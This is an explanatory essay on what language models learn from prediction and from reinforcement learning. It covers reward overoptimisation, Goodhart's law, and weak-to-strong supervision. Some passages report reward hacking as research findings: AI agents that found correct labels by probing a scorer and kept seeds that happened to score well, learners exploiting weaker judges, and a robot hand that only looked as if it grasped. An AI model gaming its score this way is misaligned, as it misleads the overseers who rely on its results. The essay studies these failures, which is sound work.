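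They then varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100, it seemed to fit an ellipse and follow it. Using a linear formula, they could recover the ellipse's dimensions from the model's internal activity almost perfectly, but the gravitational force less accurately. With only two positions, the reverse was true. Two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how its path will bend, so the model has to work out something equivalent to the force. They had also fixed the sun's mass, so the force depended only on position, which made it easier to learn.

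The model given 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Minimising the loss therefore favoured Kepler's method, and a model learned Newton's only because Liu and colleagues limited its input. They chose that limit because they already knew the form of the law, knowledge that would not be available in a search for an unknown law.

Other papers from 2026 report mixed results. *JEPA-Anything* reports that a model trained on simulated orbits, without physical labels, recovered Kepler's relation between the size of an orbit and how often the planet completes it. The fitted exponent was −1.4991, against a true value of −1.5. That result came from a single run, and it is again Kepler's law rather than Newton's. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* adds separate losses for force, energy and angular momentum to next-token training. This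 rewards the model directly for representing the physics, but only because the researchers supply the laws. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* finds that video models trained only to predict pixels learn physical laws to varying degrees. It suggests that progress on real footage will probably need a stronger training signal for brief events such as impacts, a problem similar to the one with rare tokens.

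More varied data could lead a model to learn Newton's law, since the same law also predicts tides, comets and falling objects. Large language models have also been trained on text about the law. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025. It shows that those models often failed to recognise where a familiar law applied, which is a different failure from being unable to discover one.

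## How far training on a fixed, checkable reward goes

Training in the orbit experiments did not reward the models for finding anything beyond the law that fitted their data. Reinforcement learning scores a system on results instead, so it can reward solutions that no one has recorded. The clearest case of a system surpassing the best humans this way is the board game Go.

### What Go had and language models mostly lack

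In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, learned without any human games. It started from random parameters, and after three days of playing itself it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

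AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, a search program uses these outputs to explore many continuations, and arrives at new move probabilities π that are usually better than the network's first guess. Training then lowers

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where z is the actual result of the game and the sum runs over the possible moves. (The full version adds a small penalty on large parameters.) The second term is a prediction loss, much like the one for text. But here the network learns to predict a stronger player, namely itself with time to search. When the network improves, the search improves too, so there is always a better player to imitate.

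Several features of Go made this possible. The rules determine who wins, so the reward measures exactly what the developers wanted. A player facing itself wins about half its games at every level, so the results stay informative as it improves. Even two players choosing moves at random produce a winner, so training can start without any prior skill.

Language models trained on mathematics or code have the first of these advantages in part, since a program can check their answers, but they usually lack the others. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, because it has so many possible outputs. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a pretrained model. The problems also tend to come from a fixed set, which doesn't get harder as the model improves.

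A fixed set gradually loses its value. The most common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. For a group of 16 attempts and a chance p of success on each,

chance that the problem gives no signal = p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

This is about 0.003% when p is 50%, but 85% when p is 99% or 1%. A model therefore learns little from problems it has mastered or from those far beyond it.

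### The curve and its ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how scores grow under these conditions. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the chips used to train neural networks). Most of them used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems, which the model went through several times. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested it on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. Its average score followed an S-shaped curve:

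gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The gain is the rise in score above its starting level, R₀, after an amount of computation C. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation that gives half the total possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula assumes the model and the training data stay the same.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 0.45 after 5,000 hours, 0.573 after 50,000 and 0.586 after 100,000. The second 50,000 hours add only 1.3 percentage points. If a better method raised the ceiling to 0.65 and changed nothing else, the model would reach 0.618 after 50,000 hours, which is above the first method's ceiling.

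The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first half had a ceiling of 0.645 and closely predicted the second half. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, fitted to the same stretch of the run, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

The ceiling depends on the whole training method, not only on the model. In these runs, some chips generate the model's attempts and others update its parameters. The two groups use different software, and small numerical differences lead them to compute different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Calculating the network's final layer more precisely on both sides raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The first figure alone could have been mistaken for the limit of what the model could learn, although much of the shortfall came from rounding.

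How much this fix helps depends on the rest of the method. When Khatri and colleagues removed it from their final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as before, but a larger model did worse without it. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, as did using larger batches. The larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Many other choices, such as how to average the loss, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

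All these scores come from problems of the same kind as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues also saw improvement on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but with small batches the AIME scores stopped improving while scores on the training kind of problem kept rising. A ceiling estimated on one set of problems may therefore predict performance on another poorly.

### Why early results don't reveal the ceiling

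Shen and colleagues found that they couldn't reliably estimate a run's ceiling until the run started levelling off. A second invented run shows why. Like the one above, it starts at 0.30 with B = 1, but it has a ceiling of 0.90 and a C_mid of 11,000 hours. Both runs score 0.350 after 1,000 hours. After 2,000 hours, the first scores 0.386 and the second 0.392, a difference that random variation could easily hide. After 100,000 hours, they score 0.586 and 0.841.

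This is consistent with the successful forecasts by Khatri and colleagues, who usually fitted a curve to half of a long run and predicted the other half. Predicting a score at twice the computation is much easier than predicting where the curve will level off. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences smaller than about 0.02 as uncertain.

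Shen and colleagues studied what determines the result of reinforcement learning by training chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch. The models first learned to predict moves in human games from Lichess. They then trained on written-out lines of play and finally on puzzles, with a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

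Pre-training loss strongly predicted the score after reinforcement learning. The size of the rank correlation between them, which would be 1 if the order matched perfectly, rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Only the runs with 20 million parameters were long enough to estimate a ceiling, and in those runs too, a lower pre-training loss went with a higher ceiling. The researchers found a similar pattern in mathematics, using 14 versions of a billion-parameter language model trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

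Next-token loss therefore seems to matter even for skills that a later reward produces. Other things matter too, since the best split of computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning shifted as budgets grew. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. A small amount of reinforcement learning was enough for a weak model, but once the model predicted games well, further pre-training helped less.

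### Problems that get harder with the model

If a model's scores level off because its training problems are no longer useful, new problems should make the scores rise again. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, tested this on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers had already trained it for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, until its scores stopped improving much.

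Zeng and colleagues wrote programs for 400 kinds of task, such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding antiderivatives. Each program can generate any number of problems at a chosen difficulty and check the answers. Training on each kind of task starts with the easiest problems. Whenever the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the hardest level so far, that task's program adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest ones.

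About 1,100 GPU-hours of the new training raised the model's average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the old run on the old problems for another 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by only 0.49 points, so the new training gained over 20 times as much per hour. The old run's slow progress was largely due to its data, and the model could still improve.

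The comparison changed both the kinds of problems and how their difficulty was set, so Zeng and colleagues also tested each change separately. With the same 256 kinds of task, adjusting the difficulty worked better than drawing problems from a fixed range. In another experiment they trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of task and tested them on 50 others. More kinds of task gave better scores, although even a single program could have generated unlimited problems. Practising one kind of task, such as sorting longer and longer lists, evidently doesn't teach a model everything it needs for other reasoning.

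This makes training language models somewhat more like training a program to play Go. In Go, a stronger opponent creates new difficulties of every kind the game allows, whereas a program that generates Sudoku puzzles can only make harder Sudoku puzzles. People also had to invent and check each of the 400 programs. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write them, but found it hard to keep the quality high without human help.

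The method relies on checking answers, which is often much easier than finding them. This could matter for training beyond human level. A program can create a Sudoku by removing numbers from a complete grid, or an integration problem by differentiating a known function, so neither the program nor a person has to solve the problem. The experiment used a small model and didn't test whether this leads to superhuman skill.

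### New ability or more reliable ability?

A higher average score doesn't show whether a model can solve anything it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out using pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct. If each attempt has a chance p of success,

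chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 10% to 45%, while its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

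Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on all the mathematics tests when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one test, Minerva, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and for problems with images.

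The change also appeared during one training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning.

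With so many attempts, a base model could get the right answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the model's correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it gave at least one valid argument. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because each program had to pass a set of tests.

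Training a model on solutions written by a stronger one did extend what it could solve, raising its pass@N at every number of attempts. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why this differs from reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 256 attempts at each problem in the 2025 AIME competition and grouped solutions with similar wording. A base model produced an average of 4.4 distinct correct solutions and 97.1 distinct wrong ones per problem. Reinforcement learning reduced these to 2.3 and 41.1. Training on a stronger model's solutions instead gave 14.4 and 67.2, which further reinforcement learning reduced to 7.0 and 16.5.

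Reinforcement learning removed some correct solutions but many more wrong ones, which explains why the average score went up. Similar wording is only a rough measure of whether two solutions use the same idea. The number of correct solutions also didn't always fall. It stayed at about 22 on the 2024 competition when reinforcement learning followed training on a stronger model's solutions.

### What longer training gained and lost

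ProRL disputes the conclusion that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing skills. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on varied reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. It used several techniques to keep training stable, and reports that the model found strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The run was much longer than most earlier experiments, so short training could explain Yue and colleagues' results.

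Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, examined the ProRL models and several others in *The Invisible Leash*. They recorded which questions each model solved at least once, because a model's average score can stay the same while it starts solving some questions and stops solving others. They gave most models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, and OLMo 256.

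| Model after reinforcement learning | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a question, it will fail all 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time. With two identical models, one would solve the question and the other would not in 46% of such cases. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, but ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost more than three times as many questions as it gained.

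Some large improvements are also not visible in the totals. On one difficult puzzle about colouring graphs, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% of the questions at the first attempt, up from 12% before training. With 2,048 attempts, both versions solved all of them. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% before training, but with 1,024 attempts it solved only 30%, compared with 40% before training. On three other kinds of puzzle, it stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested, which supports the claim that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

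Results on small tests need more caution. With 8,192 attempts, the base model solved 28 of the 30 questions in the 2024 AIME competition (93.3%), and the earlier ProRL model solved 25 (83.3%). The "base" model in these comparisons had already been trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

Wu and colleagues also compared methods on the same model and the same mathematics problems. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with one attempt, and training on written solutions scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, reinforcement learning scored 55.2% and training on written solutions scored 66.9%. More training therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the number of questions a model can solve. But training on written solutions requires a source for them, and a model meant to surpass the best people can't rely on a better teacher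 to provide them.

### Where the two sides differ

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so every correct solution is literally already in the base model's distribution. It is more useful to ask how improbable success was before training. If a base model fails 16,384 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt is probably below about 0.02%, but it could be one in 100,000 or one in 10⁵⁰. These experiments therefore can't show whether a model meets Byrnes's standard of regularly finding answers with a probability like 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base model.

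Shen and colleagues avoided part of this problem, because a chess position has few enough moves that they could estimate the probability of each. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved in the larger models.

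They count the promotion of an improbable move as discovery. Yue and colleagues might count the same change as sharpening, because a move with a 4% probability has a 99.5% chance of turning up at least once in 128 attempts. The difference fades on longer tasks. Suppose a solution needs three such moves in a row. The base model finds all three about once in 15,600 attempts. If training raises each to 60%, the model succeeds more than a fifth of the time:

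0.04³ = 0.000064, but 0.6³ = 0.216

For a task with 20 such steps, the base model's chance of success would be about 10⁻²⁸, so no practical amount of sampling would reveal the ability. Training could still build it gradually by rewarding some of the steps separately or starting with shorter tasks. Making steps more reliable can therefore produce an ability the base model lacked in practice, even if each step was already familiar.

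A high pass@N can also overstate how useful a base model is. Someone with a program that checks answers can generate 1,000 attempts and keep the one that passes, but without such a program, the right answer is hard to pick out from the 999 others. In that case, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% gives people an ability they couldn't have used before.

For the models and problems tested so far, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' claim that most of the improvement comes on questions the base model could already solve occasionally. But it doesn't support a general rule that reinforcement learning can't go further. After ProRL training, models solved some questions that the base model hadn't, and Shen and colleagues cite other work in which models combined skills from pre-training into new ones. A 2026 study of how training selects between strategies also finds that pass@N rises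 on some tasks and falls on others.

The language models in these experiments were also much smaller than the leading ones, and most had far less reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities. Zeng and colleagues showed that better problems could restart progress, but they reported ordinary scores, which don't show whether the model's range also grew.

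### Comparisons with skilled people

We can't tell from any of these experiments how the language models compare with human experts. A score of 0.645 on a set of mathematics problems is the share of problems the model solved, and the researchers didn't ask mathematicians to solve them under the same conditions.

Anthropic has published a comparison on a task with a checkable reward, making a program that trains an AI model run faster. By its own account, its model achieved a speed-up of about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. A fourfold improvement repeated nearly three times would give the same result:

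4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The model's 52-fold improvement is well beyond the stated human reference of fourfold, which is for one skilled person working for up to about a day. That reference doesn't show what the best specialist, or a team with several weeks, could achieve. The first fourfold improvement is usually the easiest to find, so the ratio of 52 to 4 doesn't mean that the model is 13 times as skilled. The result also comes from Anthropic itself and covers a single task.

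Even if an independent group confirmed the figure, that wouldn't show that reinforcement learning produced the skill. Large language models are trained on text that includes a lot of fast code and many explanations of how to write it. Training on solutions from other models may have added techniques, and reinforcement learning may then have made the model better at choosing among them. A model that can run its program after each change can also find improvements by trial and error during the test. Some high scores come from cheating on the check, which the next section discusses.

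A language model may already have a skill before it is trained against a reward, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself. To find out when a language model gained a skill, researchers would need to save versions from each stage of training and give them all the same task, tools and amount of time. They would also need to give the earlier versions many attempts, since a base model that reached a 52-fold speed-up once in 1,000 tries would have had the skill before the reward made it reliable. If the base model never came close, that would be better evidence that later training had added something.

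## What happens when the score is an imperfect measure of the goal

If a test suite passes a program that doesn't do its job, training makes such programs more likely, just as it does with programs that work. Most scores contain some errors of this kind. The harder training selects for a high score, the more it also selects for outputs that the score overrates.

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent with a standard deviation of 1 each. Someone generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 4.6 above the mean, but only 2.3 of this is quality. The rest is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent, normally distributed quality and error:

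expected true gain = apparent gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Random error of this kind makes the score too optimistic, but quality still rises whenever the score does. Quality falls only if its relationship to the score changes as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a learned judge's training data, the judge gives extra points for length. Selection then produces answers longer than any in that data, and past some point the extra length no longer helps. Researchers call it overoptimisation when a rising score stops improving the true result or makes it worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

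### A true score that rises and then falls

Collecting enough human ratings to measure this effect would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, and treated its scores as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters and labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked how the large reward model scored them.

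One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Choosing from more answers moves the output further from the model's usual behaviour, by an amount that depends only on n:

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this divergence, the true score under best-of-n closely followed

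true score = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | Divergence (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
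| about 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to taking the answer with the highest proxy score out of about 148. When there are 24 million answers, the one with the highest proxy score is no better than an answer picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. The return to zero in this example is far outside the range they tested.

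For reinforcement learning, the formula d(α − β ln d) fitted the results. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than the other method did for the same improvement, so a given divergence doesn't correspond to the same improvement in both. Penalising divergence had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

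Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their errors lowered the true score more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the proxy overestimated that score by almost the same amount. This is mildly reassuring about more capable learners, but the comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also say that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

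The experiment also leaves out human error. In an earlier project cited in the paper, people trained a simulated robot hand by judging its movements, and it learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A proxy that predicted those judgments perfectly would have rewarded the same behaviour.

### How much optimisation the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It also reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse, so length was not the only error that training exploited.

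Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any way of choosing answers that relies on M comparisons and keeps the divergence within K,

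expected true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is small, the model can't move far enough to use what the comparisons reveal. If K is large, the comparisons run out of information about which answers are better, and further optimisation has nothing reliable to follow.

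Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit on the gain slowly. If every answer were relevant, 600 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 would allow at most 5.2σ, which is 37% more for 500 times as much data.

In this theory, the ideal proxy for an answer is its expected true score given all the comparisons. Optimising this proxy harder can stop raising the true score, but it can't lower it on average, because answers with little evidence behind them already get conservative scores. The falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that real reward models' scores for unfamiliar answers aren't conservative enough.

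Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true scores and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score reached, compared with 80.3% for √M. But plain ln M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(ln M) when some labels were wrong. The experiment supports slow growth with data more firmly than the exact formula. It also used no human raters, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged model instead of training one.

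The practical advice for developers is to let a model's distance from its starting point grow only with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. It can also help to collect new comparisons on the model's latest answers periodically, so that the proxy learns about the kinds of answer that training has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k such rounds would add βd ln k to the final true score, assuming α and β stay the same from round to round, but they didn't test this.

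### When rare errors dominate the average

The penalty on divergence is supposed to keep a model close to answers that the proxy can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, however small. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

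The theorem applies when the rewards of the starting model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite average. For any target reward, however high, and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy has an average reward above the target while staying within that divergence of the starting model. If the true value V is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average, so the proxy can rise without limit while the true value barely improves.

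The proof works by making a few extreme answers slightly less rare. Take a threshold t, and raise the chance of a reward above t to 10/t. This adds roughly 10 or more to the average reward, since each of those answers earns more than t. The divergence it costs depends on how rare such answers were to begin with:

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence if the old chance was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if the old chance was e^(−t) (light tail) |
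|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in average reward requires a smaller change in the model's behaviour as the threshold rises. In the last row, the model behaves normally in 99,999 answers out of 100,000 and produces one with an enormous reward. A user would hardly notice a difference, but the average reward would rise by at least 10.

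The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, and that each token the model chooses is simply added to the text so far. Both are true of ordinary training on single answers. The theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality, but it proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also get a high reward, and that which policy training finds depends on how the training proceeds.

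They also prove a more hopeful result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the rewards vary continuously, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy rise without limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes large errors on middling ones, overrating them as often as it underrates them. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. But if the errors are large enough, nearly all of the highest scores go to middling answers that the judge overrated, so demanding a higher score doesn't produce better answers.

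Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed, although the result for one set of random texts was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model would reward unusually highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, whereas the theorem requires a large rise in reward from a small divergence. However, there are far too many possible texts for any search to rule out extreme rewards.

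If those results are typical, heavy tails don't explain why the true scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that error and quality aren't independent, which fits the example of answers that get longer and worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Giving the reward an upper limit prevents the runaway case, and a pass-or-fail test has such a limit built in. But the limit doesn't stop a program from passing by cheating. Limits can also distort the goal. If developers cap the penalty for losses in a system that trades shares, a ruinous loss can be penalised no more than a large one, so the system isn't trained to avoid it any more strongly.

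### Can a weaker judge train a stronger learner?

Suppose a judge approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A model that is always right scores 0.95 on average and one that is always wrong scores 0.05, so training favours correct answers even if the judge could never have found them. But suppose the judge always approves one kind of wrong answer, perhaps one with a confident and official-looking citation. A model that gives only such answers scores 1, more than a model that is always right. These answers might be so rare at the start of training that the judge's measured accuracy is still about 95%. For reinforcement learning, the judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than which of its errors the model can learn to cause.

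The danger is smaller if the weaker judge labels a fixed set of examples, because the learner then has no influence over where the errors fall. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels:

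performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%, whereas a student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the figure rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when the loss included an extra term that rewarded the student for being confident even when it disagreed with the teacher. On chess puzzles, the student recovered over 40% when it was only somewhat stronger than its teacher, but almost nothing from the smallest teachers. When the task was to predict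 which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This result is the most relevant of the three to training assistants, because a reward model has to make the same kind of prediction.

The students probably did better than their teachers because they had already learned much of what they needed in pre-training, and the labels mainly specified the task. The teacher's mistakes may also have been hard to learn, since larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones, even though the training rewarded copying. But when the gap between student and teacher was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the labels once. With unlimited labels, a student trained in this simple way should end up copying the teacher perfectly, which would remove its advantage.

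*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. It finds that the main limits come from the weak model's quality and the training objective, and it warns against training too long. Other theories attribute the student's success to larger capacity, stronger penalties on complicated solutions, or stopping training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) questions whether the student needs any such advantage over its teacher.

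Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiment may differ from supervising superhuman systems. GPT-4's training text contained plenty of human-level work on these tasks, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out. A superhuman model may also be much better at predicting people's mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting GPT-2's, which would make it more likely to copy them.

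A more recent paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reports much larger gains on one benchmark. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, look for better methods. The task was again to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers, with a student of 4 billion parameters and a teacher of half a billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

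The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another that worked on mathematics failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The 97% may also partly reflect overoptimisation, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out the correct label by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

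These experiments all used fixed examples. When a model trains by reinforcement learning against a weaker judge, its own answers determine which of the judge's errors affect training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhou in which models trained on school mathematics problems against judges that didn't have the correct answers. The judges approved a growing share of answers, but the share that were correct stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted the same errors, so switching judges might not have helped much.

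The paper also examines whether such exploitation depends on how capable the judge is or on how far the learner is ahead of it. Weaker judges from the same family were exploited sooner, as in another 2026 experiment that the paper cites. This doesn't seem to be because weaker judges miss more arithmetic slips, since slips were about as common under the strongest of three judges (9 of 40 errors examined) as under the weakest (10 of 40). The paper provides little evidence about learners that are far ahead of their judge, since only one of its comparisons used a judge smaller than the learner, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the learner did.

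One proposed remedy is to have a second copy of the learner argue against the first in front of the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this with a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that is weaker than the learner, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper measures how well the judge's verdicts match the correct answers, and counts a decline during training as reward hacking, or exploiting errors in the score. Training with debate reduced reward hacking. The questions had known answers so that the researchers could check the judge, and debate may help less on questions where nobody can determine which side is right.

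Even a strong judge has limits, because marking an answer wrong can teach a model to stop guessing but doesn't give it the right answer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models to answer questions or say "I don't know". Models trained with Anthropic's Sonnet as the judge did about as well as untrained models that declined to answer whenever their own 32 attempts disagreed too much, with both declining equally often. Across the comparisons, the trained models' true reward ranged from 0.4 points lower to 1.8 points higher.

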